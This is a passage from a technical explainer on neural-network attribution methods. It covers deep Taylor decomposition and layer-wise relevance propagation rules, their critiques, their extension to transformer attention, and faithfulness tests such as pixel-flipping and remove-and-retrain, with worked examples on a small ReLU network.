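h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), f = h₁ + h₂.

For the input x = (2, 1), the hidden neurons are h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3, and the output is 4.

The output neuron starts with a relevance of 4. To pass it down, DTD expands f as a function of h₁ and h₂, with a slope of 1 for each. ReLU activations can't be negative, so f is zero only at the root (0, 0). The hidden neurons therefore receive relevances equal to their activations, 1 and 3.

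Next, DTD treats each hidden neuron's relevance as a function of the two inputs and expands it at its own root point. Each expansion gives every input a message, which is the part of the neuron's relevance assigned to that input. An input's score is the sum of its messages. Finding a root is now easy because an active neuron computes a weighted sum, which is zero everywhere along a line (or a plane, if there are more inputs).

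In a deeper network, a hidden neuron's relevance is a function of everything above it, and this function is almost as complicated as the network itself. DTD replaces it with a simple approximation called a relevance model. In this model, the relevance of neuron k is Rₖ = aₖcₖ, where aₖ is the neuron's activation and cₖ is a factor treated as constant near the current input. In the small network, cₖ is exactly 1 for both hidden neurons.

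For deeper layers, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the factor should be roughly constant. With the z⁺ rule described below, the factor for a neuron j one layer down is

cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ⁺ × [aₖ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ⁺] × cₖ,

where wⱼₖ is the weight from neuron j to neuron k, and the plus sign means that negative weights count as zero. The activation aⱼ affects cⱼ only through sums over many neurons, so changing it a little should not change cⱼ much. This is a plausibility argument and not a proof, and it is presumably weaker where a few neurons dominate those sums.

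Montavon and colleagues also trained a small extra model to predict the relevance of hidden neurons. On the digit images, the resulting heatmaps were about as good as those from the constant-factor version, but the scores only approximately added up to the output. The constant-factor version needs no training and became the basis for the rules.

### The general rule

Suppose neuron k is active, so that aₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ, where bₖ is the bias. To find a root, start at the current activations of the lower layer and move in some direction v, which has one component vⱼ for each lower neuron:

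ãⱼ = aⱼ − t vⱼ.

The neuron reaches zero when Σⱼ ãⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ = 0, which happens at t = aₖ / Σⱼ vⱼwⱼₖ. The slope of Rₖ with respect to aⱼ is wⱼₖcₖ, and the distance from the root is t vⱼ. Multiplying the two gives the message from k to j:

Rⱼ←ₖ = wⱼₖcₖ × t vⱼ = [ vⱼwⱼₖ / Σⱼ vⱼwⱼₖ ] × Rₖ.

The fractions add up to 1, so the neuron passes on exactly what it received. An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on. The constant cₖ has disappeared into Rₖ, so nobody has to calculate it or the root point. Only the direction v remains to be chosen, and each choice gives a propagation rule:

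- The w² rule sets vⱼ = wⱼₖ, which is the shortest way to a root. Each share is proportional to wⱼₖ².
- LRP-0 sets vⱼ = aⱼ and so heads straight for the origin. Each share is proportional to aⱼwⱼₖ, the amount that neuron j contributed to the weighted sum.
- The z⁺ rule sets vⱼ = aⱼ where the weight is positive and 0 elsewhere, so it reduces only the neurons that excite k. Each share is proportional to aⱼwⱼₖ⁺.
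- The gamma rule sets vⱼ = aⱼ(1 + γ) where the weight is positive and aⱼ elsewhere. Each share is proportional to aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺). With γ = 0 this is LRP-0, and as γ grows it approaches the z⁺ rule.
- The epsilon rule moves in the same direction as LRP-0 but stops before the root. Each share is aⱼwⱼₖ / (ε + Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ), with the bias counted in the sum if there is one.

### The same prediction under each rule

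In the small network, the rules differ mainly in how they handle h₁, which x₁ raises and x₂ lowers. Under LRP-0, x₁ contributes 2 to h₁ and x₂ contributes −1. These add up to the relevance of h₁, which is 1, so the messages from h₁ are also 2 and −1. The contributions to h₂ are 2 and 1, and the messages from h₂ are the same. The totals are 4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

With γ = 1, positive weights count double, so the contributions to h₁ become 4 and −1. Dividing by their sum of 3 gives messages of 4/3 and −1/3. The z⁺ rule gives all the relevance of h₁ to x₁ because x₂ has a negative weight. The w² rule splits each hidden neuron's relevance equally between its inputs because all four weights have the same square.

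| Rule | Root point for h₁ | Root point for h₂ | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (2/3, 2/3) | (0, 0) | 10/3 | 2/3 |
| z⁺ | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| w² | (3/2, 3/2) | (1/2, −1/2) | 2 | 2 |

Every row except the epsilon rule's adds up to 4. The epsilon rule loses the relevance that remains at its reference point. With ε = 1 for both hidden neurons, the scores are 2.5 and 0.25, so 1.25 is lost. Practical values of ε are usually much smaller. The loss is partly intended, because it most affects neurons whose positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

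For positive inputs, this network computes x₁ + max(x₁, x₂). At (2, 1), x₂ is the smaller input, so changing it slightly doesn't affect the output, and LRP-0 gives it a score of zero. Shapley values also account for the case where x₁ is missing and x₂ alone produces an output of 1. With a zero baseline, v({1}) = 4, v({2}) = 1 and v({1, 2}) = 4, so the Shapley values are 3.5 and 0.5. The gamma rule gives the same scores here when gamma is 1/2, but this is a coincidence. At (3, 1), the Shapley value of x₂ is still 0.5, while the same gamma rule gives it 0.43.

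The w² scores are the hardest to defend as an account of this input. The rule ignores input values when it splits a neuron's relevance, so x₂ would get half of the output even at (2, 0), where x₂ is zero. It ignores them because it allows any real number as an input, so zero doesn't count as absence. One of its root points in the table has a negative coordinate, which would be impossible if the inputs were ReLU activations.

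Montavon and colleagues derived another rule, called zᴮ, for pixels, which have a known minimum and maximum. The rule moves each pixel towards whichever limit reduces the neuron's activation, so the root is always a possible image. If both inputs of the small network had to lie between 0 and 3, this rule would give 2.5 and 1.5. On the two-digit images, both the w² and zᴮ heatmaps were blurred. The w² heatmaps were not perfectly aligned with the digits, while the zᴮ heatmaps covered the whole digit and lined up with it.

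### Small changes in the input

One practical reason to prefer the z⁺ rule to LRP-0 is that its scores change smoothly as x₂ passes x₁. Suppose the input moves from (2, 1.99) to (2, 2.01). The output barely changes, from 4 to 4.01, but the LRP-0 scores jump from (4, 0) to (2, 2.01). Before the move, the contributions to h₁ are 2 and −1.99, which nearly cancel, but LRP-0 passes both back in full. After the move, h₁ is inactive and passes nothing back. The z⁺ rule passes back only 0.01 from h₁ before the move, so its scores change only from (2.01, 1.99) to (2, 2.01).

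Montavon, Samek and Müller show the same contrast in a ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs. They also moved a handwritten 2 across the field of view of a trained network. The network's output changed relatively little and the DTD scores were reasonably continuous, but the scores from gradients and from the single Taylor expansion varied strongly. Smoothness across nearly identical inputs is a good reason to trust a score more, though a rule that gave every input feature the same share would also be smooth.

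### The rules came before the theory

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is older than deep Taylor decomposition, the theory that now justifies it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, July 2015) defined LRP by a set of constraints rather than a formula. Each neuron must pass on as much relevance as it receives, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. The paper states that different algorithms could satisfy these constraints and give different results. It also discusses Taylor expansion, but as an alternative way to divide up a prediction.

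The constraints allow many possible explanations, including useless ones. Montavon and colleagues point out that spreading the output evenly over all pixels, or giving all of it to the first pixel, conserves the output and never produces a negative score. They described the choice of rules in LRP as "mainly heuristic" and developed DTD to justify it. All five of them had also written the LRP paper, with one other colleague.

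DTD provides a derivation for some of the existing rules. The αβ rule from the LRP paper distributes α times a neuron's relevance among its positive contributions and subtracts β times that relevance among its negative ones, with α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule, which DTD derives. Other settings, including the popular α = 2 and β = 1, have no such derivation. The w² and zᴮ rules originated in DTD. The gamma rule came later, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* by Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019).

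Montavon and colleagues compared their rules with older LRP settings on the digit images and on two large image networks, CaffeNet and GoogleNet, with mixed results. Without any tuning, their rules produced similar-looking heatmaps across all of these networks. The best LRP settings varied by network. Setting α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet but tended to make the heatmaps too sparse on GoogleNet. Yet the LRP heatmaps were sharper and assigned less evidence to irrelevant parts of the image. The researchers left the reason to future work.

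A derivation is also weaker support for a rule if a different choice of direction would have justified a different rule. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that DTD has no counterpart to Shapley's uniqueness proof, and they also dispute the root points themselves. The choice makes a large difference in the table above, where x₂ receives anywhere from none of the output to half of it.

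### A different rule for each layer

People rarely use one rule throughout a network. Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend choosing a rule for each layer, and they explain their choices by the position of the root point. LRP-0 treats positive and negative contributions equally and follows the gradient closely, but its root point, the origin, is far from the data, so they would keep it for simple functions, such as the very top layers. The epsilon rule has a root point closer to the input and suits the upper layers, where every neuron connects to every neuron in the layer below.

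The convolutional layers further down apply the same small filters across the whole image. When many of these layers are stacked, it is hard to tell whether a single pixel helped or hurt the prediction. The gamma and z⁺ rules favour positive contributions, so they tend to highlight whole features instead of a mixture of positive and negative pixels. The first layer uses the zᴮ rule if the inputs are pixels and the w² rule if they can be any real number. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest starting with z⁺ in every hidden layer, because it has no parameter to set.

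Some layers multiply values together instead of taking a weighted sum. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design for text and other sequences, multiplies a signal by a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal gets through. Researchers had proposed splitting the relevance equally between the signal and the gate, splitting it in proportion to their values, or giving all of it to the signal. DTD supports the last option, because only the signal changes between the input and the nearest root, where it is zero, and a quantity that doesn't change gets no relevance. In experiments on standard LSTMs, this rule also clearly outperformed the other two, although other rules can be better for customised designs.

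Samek, Arras and colleagues applied that rule to a model that answers questions about pictures of geometric objects, and used the epsilon rule in the rest of the part that processes the question. They recorded the three highest-scoring words in each question. For questions about whether two objects had the same shape, "shape" was among the top three 5,534 times with LRP and 3,001 times with occlusion. With gradient times input, the most frequent words were "object", "the" and "thing". The LRP result is more plausible to a human reader, but it may not be more faithful to the model.

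The rules take little computation. For z⁺, the software sets the negative weights to zero and computes each upper neuron's weighted sum. It divides the neuron's relevance by that sum, sends the quotients back through the same weights, and multiplies the result at each lower neuron by that neuron's activation. Libraries already use these operations to train networks, which is why LRP is much faster than methods that run the model many times. However, the software needs access to every layer and a suitable rule for each one. Neuralization rewrites models without layers so that they meet this requirement.

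### When the frameworks agree

Samek and colleagues collected four propositions about when practical methods match Shapley values, a single Taylor expansion or deep Taylor decomposition. One of these methods, integrated gradients, averages each feature's slope along the straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the feature's distance from the baseline.

The first proposition concerns linear models without a bias, where, as already described, occlusion, Taylor expansion and Shapley values all give wᵢxᵢ. Integrated gradients and LRP-0 give the same scores, because the amount a feature adds in a linear model doesn't depend on the other features.

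Occlusion, Shapley values and Taylor expansion can disagree when a model is nonlinear, even if its features don't interact. Take f = x₁² + x₂² at the input (2, 1). Each feature adds the same amount in any order, so occlusion and Shapley values both give 4 and 1. A first-order Taylor expansion at the origin gives 0 and 0, because both slopes are zero there.

The second and third propositions concern deep ReLU networks without biases. In these networks, integrated gradients along the line from the origin and LRP-0 applied in every layer both give the same scores as a single Taylor expansion just next to the origin, which are gradient times input. This weakens the case for LRP-0 as a remedy for noisy gradients, because it gives the scores that DTD was meant to improve on, even though each of its steps can be derived from DTD. In the small network, the slopes are 2 and 0 along the whole line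 from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so all three methods give (4, 0).

According to the fourth proposition, applying the gamma rule to a layer is the same as taking one step of DTD with the search direction given earlier, assuming the factor c is constant. A similar argument covers the epsilon rule. When γ or ε is above zero, neither rule generally matches a single Taylor expansion of the whole network, and the review lists neither as an instance of Shapley values.

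Occlusion matches none of the three frameworks in a deep ReLU network. In the small network, removing x₁ lowers the output from 4 to 1 and removing x₂ leaves it at 4, so the scores are 3 and 0, which sum to one less than the output. Shapley values and DTD scores both sum to the output, but this doesn't guarantee that they agree when the model is nonlinear. The proof that Shapley values are unique therefore doesn't support an LRP heatmap of a deep network, even if the heatmap's scores sum exactly to the output.

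## Does the Taylor theory justify the explanations built on it?

The theoretical support for LRP heatmaps of deep networks therefore has to come from Taylor expansions. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview, co-written by Samek, that credits LRP with a "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". After going through the theory step by step, they concluded that it doesn't justify this trust.

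### Root points have to stay close to the input

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning its inputs fall into regions within which the slopes are constant. A first-order Taylor expansion is exact if the root point lies in the same region as the input. If the root point lies in another region, the slopes there may be completely different, and nothing limits the error.

In the small network from the previous section, both hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), are active at the input (2, 1). The Taylor expansions at the root points in the earlier table are exact because every root point lies on the edge of the region where both neurons stay active, and DTD uses the slopes from the active side.

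In a deeper network, a hidden neuron's relevance depends on all the layers above it. A step long enough to switch off one neuron can also switch others on or off, which changes the slopes. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't leave more room for the root points. A valid root point for a layer must still lie in the same linear region as the layer's current activations, as defined by the rest of the network up to the output. The constant factor c in the relevance model can also be constant only within such a region.

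Nothing in the propagation rules keeps root points inside the input's linear region. To measure how often they leave it, Sixt and Landgraf built an untrained network with three layers, ten inputs, ten neurons per hidden layer, random weights, and biases of zero or less. For 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, they calculated the root points explicitly and compared the network's slopes there with its slopes at the input. The slopes should always have matched, but none of the four rules they tested (LRP-0, gamma, w² and z⁺) reached 100%, and gamma with γ = 1 matched in 38.70% of cases. In 13.85% of cases, that rule's root point gave exactly the same output as the input, so the difference between the two points can't explain the output.

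Points in the same region must have equal slopes, but points in different regions can have equal slopes too, so the true proportion in the same region may be even lower. The experiment was meant to refute a general claim, and a tiny untrained network is enough for that. It is weaker evidence of how large the errors are in a trained image classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse, because they can have far more regions.

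They also reject two possible fixes. The first is to require biases of zero or less, as Montavon and colleagues did, so that the origin is always a root point. The neuron max(0, x − 1) meets this requirement and outputs 2 at x = 3, but its output and slope are both zero at the origin, so an expansion there explains none of that output. The second is to replace ReLU with a smooth function such as Softplus, which has no separate linear regions. Each layer's expansion then adds another order of derivatives, and it is unclear how these derivatives behave in long chains.

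Better rules probably can't remove the tension between choosing a useful root point and keeping the first-order expansion exact. A useful root point, such as the photograph with the building blurred, almost certainly lies in a different linear region from the input, while one in the same region may look nearly identical to the input. *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) starts from research suggesting that roots can lie beyond the locally linear region. Choosing such roots more carefully may well improve the heatmaps, but the expansion is not exact for them.

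### How much freedom is left?

The choice of root point can change the scores almost without limit, even where every expansion is exact. In the small network, h₁ is zero at every point (t, t), so any of these points can serve as its root. If h₂ keeps its root at (0, 0), the scores are 4 − t for x₁ and t for x₂. Setting t = 0 gives the LRP-0 scores and t = 1 gives the z⁺ scores. Setting t = 4 gives the whole output to x₂, and t = 10 gives −6 and 10. All of these conserve the output. If the inputs must lie between 0 and 3, so must t, but x₂ can still receive anything from none to three-quarters of the output.

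Sixt and Landgraf prove a more general result for deep ReLU networks, in two parts. The first is that if each root point stays fixed while the input moves within its region, the scores equal gradient times input plus a term that is constant across the region. This extends the known result for LRP-0, the only standard rule with fixed root points.

Under the other rules, the root points move with the input. A neuron's relevance is a slope multiplied by the distance from the root, a − ã. The expansion one layer down uses the slope of that relevance, which depends on how fast ã moves when a changes. DTD doesn't restrict this rate, so one can choose it to obtain any scores. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory could justify any explanation.

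This proof concerns the theory in its most general form. The standard rules don't use the extra freedom, because they treat c as constant, which removes the rate from the calculation. This makes the rules definite, but the assumption that c is constant did not hold in the experiment. DTD requires a choice at every neuron, whereas Shapley values require only the choice of a value function.

This removes one reason for believing that an LRP heatmap is right, namely that its rule was derived from Taylor's theorem, but it doesn't show that any particular heatmap is wrong.

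### Why some rules give every class the same heatmap

The z⁺ rule has a more visible problem, which is that its explanations of different outputs can become nearly identical in a deep network. In a simple example, every layer has two neurons, A and B. Neuron A always passes 70% of its relevance to the A below it and 30% to the B below. Neuron B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. Explaining the output of A starts with all the relevance on A, so the next layer receives 0.7 and 0.3. Explaining the output of B gives 0.4 and 0.6. One layer further down, the two explanations are (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48). The gap in A's share shrinks to 30% of its previous size at each layer, and after five layers it is about a quarter of a percentage point.

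The shares in each layer form a matrix, and passing relevance through several layers multiplies these matrices. When all their entries are positive, the product quickly approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single column. Relevance then reaches the input in the same pattern whichever class it started from. Only the total can differ, and software usually removes that difference too by rescaling heatmaps before displaying them.

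LRP-0 avoids this because it allows negative shares. If A passes 200% of its relevance to A and −100% to B, while B passes 200% to B and −100% to A, the gap between their relevance scores triples at every layer. The explanation depends strongly on the class, but small irregularities grow in the same way, and LRP-0 heatmaps are noisy.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested many methods that send modified scores backwards through a network, including DTD, LRP and guided backpropagation. Only DeepLIFT, which compares a neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, gave explanations that depended on the parameters of the later layers. The others seemed to respond mostly to image structure that the earlier layers detect. As Sixt and Landgraf point out, someone could retrain the last layers for a new task without changing the z⁺ explanation. Altering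 the model to answer "sphere" instead of "cube" would not change it either.

The z⁺ rule is the one Montavon and colleagues derived for hidden layers, so the derivation did not prevent this failure. People who work on LRP had noticed signs of it. Sixt and Landgraf quote advice from Montavon, Samek and Müller to use few fully connected layers, so that relevance stays connected to the concept the model predicts.

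### Mixed rules, and judging by results

One reply is that nobody should use z⁺ throughout a network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019) compared uniform rules, which treat every layer the same way, with composites, which use different rules in different layers. For an image with a cat and a dog, the uniform rules' heatmaps for VGG-16 differed little or not at all between "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog". Heatmaps from composites with z⁺ in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers do change with the class.

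Sixt and Landgraf accept that composites help but think they only partly fix the problem. Convolutional layers mix little information between distant parts of an image, so LRP-0 can set how much relevance each part receives, while z⁺ fills in the detail, which is the same for every class. If the last convolutional layer has an 8 by 8 grid, the choice of class can only brighten or dim 64 patches. That is enough to separate a cat from a dog beside it, but probably not to separate the evidence for two classes when it lies in the same place, such as the shape and texture of one animal.

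Another reply is to judge rules by their performance. The 2019 comparison measured how precisely the relevance fell on labelled objects in ImageNet and PASCAL VOC. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) still cites DTD as a foundation, but its evidence is mostly experimental. Its software, DynamicLRP, assigns a rule to each basic operation, such as an addition or a matrix product, instead of each type of layer. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 99.92% of the 31,465 steps in 15 very different architectures. On a test that removes pixels in order of relevance, it scored 1.77 on a VGG network, against 1.69 for a specialised implementation.

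For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute values. In the sum 3 + (−1) = 2, this gives the negative term a quarter of the relevance, as if it had helped to raise the total. LRP-0 would give it −1/2. A rule like this may work well, but it is supported by test scores and not by Taylor's theorem. Defending LRP by its performance is reasonable, but it concedes much of the critics' point and depends entirely on whether the tests are good.

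### Two answers for attention

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, raise the same question about derivations in a new setting. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a step called attention, each token collects information from the others. The network compares the token's "query" vector with every other token's "key" vector, and each comparison gives a number zᵢ. A function called softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

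aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The result is a weighted sum of the tokens' "value" vectors, o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ. The weights aᵢ depend on the input, but the ordinary rules assume fixed weights.

*AttnLRP* (2024) derives rules for these operations within DTD. For products, each term aᵢvᵢ receives relevance in proportion to its part of the sum, and the two factors get half each:

R(aᵢ) = R(vᵢ) = ½ × (aᵢvᵢ / o) × R(o).

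The same rule applies to the products of queries and keys. For softmax, the rule is

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ × [R(aᵢ) − aᵢ Σⱼ R(aⱼ)].

Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and both have a value of 4. The output is 4, and the two weight-value products receive relevance of 3 and 1. Each product's relevance is split equally between its weight and its value, so the weights receive 1.5 and 0.5, and so do the values. The softmax rule then multiplies z₁ by 1.5 − 0.75 × 2 = 0, and z₂ also gets zero. This makes sense because moving attention between two equal values doesn't change the output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules as conserving relevance locally, but here the softmax rule loses the relevance assigned to the weights, which is half of the output.

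An older method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. In the example, the values receive 3 and 1, and no relevance is lost. But CP-LRP can't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another, which is why *AttnLRP* criticises it as unfaithful.

CP-LRP resembles the rule for gates in LSTMs, which gives the signal all the relevance and the gate none. Like a gate, an attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that scales a signal. Researchers have therefore used DTD to justify giving all the relevance to the signal in one architecture and splitting it equally in another. Different root points or approximations can account for this difference, but this is the looseness that Sixt and Landgraf described.

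### Where LRP and leave-one-out disagree

The equal split also has the odd consequence that the explanation depends on where the programmer put the brackets, even when the function is the same. When three inputs are multiplied, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, a program that computes (2 × 3) × 4 first splits the relevance into 12 for the bracket and 12 for the 4, then splits the bracket's share, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. A program that computes 2 × (3 × 4) gives 12, 6 and 6. Shapley values with a zero baseline would be 8 each.

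You and colleagues confirmed the effect in two small attention networks without softmax, trained on handwritten digits of 14 by 14 pixels. The networks had the same weights and differed only in the order of their matrix multiplications, yet their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79 instead of 1. The correlation between AttnLRP and leave-one-out, which occludes one pixel or token at a time, was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out.

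The next experiment used BERT, a transformer with 12 layers, on sentences from film reviews (SST) and on full reviews (IMDB). Besides measuring the correlation with leave-one-out, You and colleagues removed tokens in order of importance. The "deletion gap" below is how much better the prediction held up when they removed the least important tokens first rather than the most important. Attention rollout, one of the methods compared, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores everything else.

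| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, treating the attention weights as constants more than doubled the agreement with leave-one-out. On IMDB it made almost no difference, possibly because longer texts contain more tokens that carry the same information. When You and colleagues switched off the softmax rule one layer at a time, the gains were largest in the middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10. They suspect that the rule's first-order approximation is the problem. If several zᵢ are large but similar, the attention weights look flat and the local slopes are a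 poor guide to the effect of removing one token, which could be large.

You et al. treat leave-one-out as the reference, but in their own table both LRP variants beat it on the deletion gap, with a gap about twice as large on IMDB. Leave-one-out also fails when two tokens can substitute for each other, as occlusion did in the model that returns the larger of two inputs. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore doesn't prove that AttnLRP is unfaithful. The bracket example is stronger evidence against the rule because it needs no reference scores.

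### Rebuilding the rules as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026) proposes a different foundation. It builds on a proof by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that a ReLU network's output equals the value of a two-player game. This game is unrelated to the one behind Shapley values.

Play starts at the output neuron and moves backwards through the network. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is can stop or continue. Larger weights make a route more likely, and a negative weight hands the turn to the opponent. An input's score is the total weight of the routes that arrive on one player's turn, minus the total weight of those that arrive on the other's. In the small network, two positive routes lead to x₁, so its score is 2. One positive and one negative route lead to x₂, so its score is 1 − 1 = 0. These scores equal the slopes at (2, 1), and the paper proves that this version of the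 game always yields the gradient. The game also records the two opposing routes to x₂, which the gradient doesn't show because they cancel.

In a second version, the players choose the routes themselves, and a "temperature" controls how widely they spread their choices. At a temperature of 1, the game reproduces the whole αβ family of LRP rules on ReLU networks, including the popular setting α = 2 and β = 1, for which DTD had no derivation. For transformers, the result holds only if one fixes the attention weights and some other quantities at their current values, much as CP-LRP does.

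These theorems prove that the rules have an exact and consistent description, without root points that fall in the wrong region, but not that the rules give the right explanation. Somebody still has to choose α, β and the game, and the paper calls its results "representation theorems, not mechanistic inevitabilities". The theorems also don't fix the insensitivity to later layers. When the researchers replaced a network's weights with random ones, the distribution of routes changed sharply, but the heatmaps kept some of their old structure.

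The paper's best experimental result also came from a method that the exact theorem doesn't cover. On 565 ImageNet images, the researchers measured how much of the relevance for a vision transformer's predictions fell on the labelled object. The exact αβ rule scored 0.509, well below the 0.644 that both AttnLRP and the gamma rule scored. A modified game with a lower temperature and other adjustments, which the researchers selected on separate validation images, reached 0.711. On pixel-flipping, which tests whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction, AttnLRP did better than either version of the game.

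## How can an explanation be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

Samek and colleagues point out that nobody can write down the correct explanation without already understanding the model. So when two tests disagree, as they did about AttnLRP and the modified network game, we can't choose between the methods by comparing both with the correct explanation.

A strange heatmap can mean either that the explanation method has failed or that the model is doing something strange, and Sixt and Landgraf note that it is hard to tell which. The horse classifier's heatmap could easily have passed for a failed explanation until Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the copyright tag.

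According to Samek and colleagues, the ideal test is to give people the explanations and measure how much better they perform a task. Such experiments are hard to set up, so researchers usually check for properties that a good explanation should have. The main one is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model responds to, whether or not the explanation looks plausible.

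### Removing the pixels that matter

Pixel-flipping tests faithfulness by removing features in order of their scores:

1. Sort the pixels from the highest attribution score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top pixel with a placeholder, such as grey.
3. Run the model on the altered image and record the output.
4. Continue with the next pixel until none are left.

The recorded outputs form a curve, and an explanation counts as more faithful if its curve falls faster. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) summarises the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. The test needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on models that aren't neural networks, such as support vector machines.

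Suppose a model computes 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, all three inputs are 1, and a removed input becomes 0. The output starts at 6. Removing the features from largest contribution to smallest gives outputs of 3, 1 and 0, which average 4/3. The reverse order gives 5, 3 and 0, which average 8/3. Pixel-flipping uses only the order of the scores, so an attribution of 3, 2 and 1 does exactly as well as one of 100, 2 and 1. The test therefore can't show whether the scores are correct shares of the prediction, even though conservation is meant to let people read them that way.

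Samek and colleagues ran the test on occlusion, integrated gradients and LRP with two image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They filled in the removed pixels with a simple inpainting algorithm. Removing pixels in the order ranked by any of the three methods lowered the output much faster than removing them in random order. Integrated gradients caused by far the steepest drop at first, but the drop then levelled off. When the 10% of pixels it ranked highest were removed from a photograph of a Greater Swiss mountain dog, the image lost most of its score but still looked almost intact.

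The altered photograph was in effect an adversarial example. Integrated gradients had found the pixels the network was most sensitive to, but not all the evidence for the dog. With occlusion and LRP, the output fell steadily until no evidence was left. The curve alone can't show which result is better, because that depends on whether the user wants to know what would make the prediction fail or what supports it.

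The same comparison, published in 2021, also measured how readable the heatmaps were and how long they took:

| | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size in bytes, VGG-16 | 698 | 5,795 | 1,828 |
| File size in bytes, ResNet-50 | 694 | 5,978 | 2,928 |
| Explanations per second, VGG-16 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 204.1 |
| Explanations per second, ResNet-50 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 188.7 |

The file sizes are averages for heatmaps saved as JPEGs. A smaller file contains less information, which is assumed to make the heatmap easier to read. Occlusion has the smallest files because it shows only roughly where the evidence is. A blank heatmap's file would be even smaller, so file size means little without a test of faithfulness. The speeds reflect the hardware of the time, but their ratios are still informative. Integrated gradients needed 25 evaluations of the network per image in this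 set-up, while LRP took about three times as long as a single prediction.

### Are the altered images too strange?

A photograph with hundreds of grey dots is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may fall because the evidence is gone or because the picture is odd. Shapley values raise the same problem, since a value function also has to fill the gaps. An explanation method that fills gaps the same way as the test probably has an advantage.

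Remove and Retrain (ROAR) tests an explanation by erasing the highest-scoring pixels from the images and training a new network on the results. Because the new network has been trained on images with blanks, a drop in its accuracy should reflect lost information. But *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) objects that the new network is not the one people use and want explained. Remove and Debias (ROAD) avoids retraining by filling each gap with a noisy interpolation. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) argues that both procedures are also flawed because altering individual pixels can't fully erase the information in a dataset.

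As a compromise, *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model on randomly masked inputs and then tests explanations with similar masks. The objection that this explains a different model still applies, though less strongly. *F-Fidelity* also points out that results depend on how much of the input the test removes, and nobody knows the right amount. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) handles this for text by averaging results over several amounts, keeping between 5% and 50% of the tokens.

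More recent tests replace the removed pixels with realistic content from an image generator. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) removes random pixels to estimate how much an image's unnatural appearance alone harms the network's predictions. With generated content, attribution methods were easier to distinguish from random removal than in older tests. For vision transformers, however, blurring the pixels or filling them with an average colour gave similar results, which suggests that these networks are less affected by unnatural images than convolutional networks are.

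In *IBO*, a similar test for microscope images of tissue, the generator fills the removed regions with healthy tissue. *IBO* (2024) reports that this brought the ranking of explanation methods much closer to a "ground truth" ranking based on how well the heatmaps overlapped marked regions. That standard assumes that the model relies on the same regions a pathologist would. A generator may also undo the removal, for example by redrawing the missing part of a dog when most of the dog is still visible.

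### Building a method to win the test

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, asked why people who trust a removal test don't search directly for the explanation that scores best on it. They combined two common measures for text. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the output as one deletes words, most important first. Sufficiency is the average shortfall from the original output as one adds words to an empty sentence in the same order. Good explanations have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, so they subtracted sufficiency from comprehensiveness.

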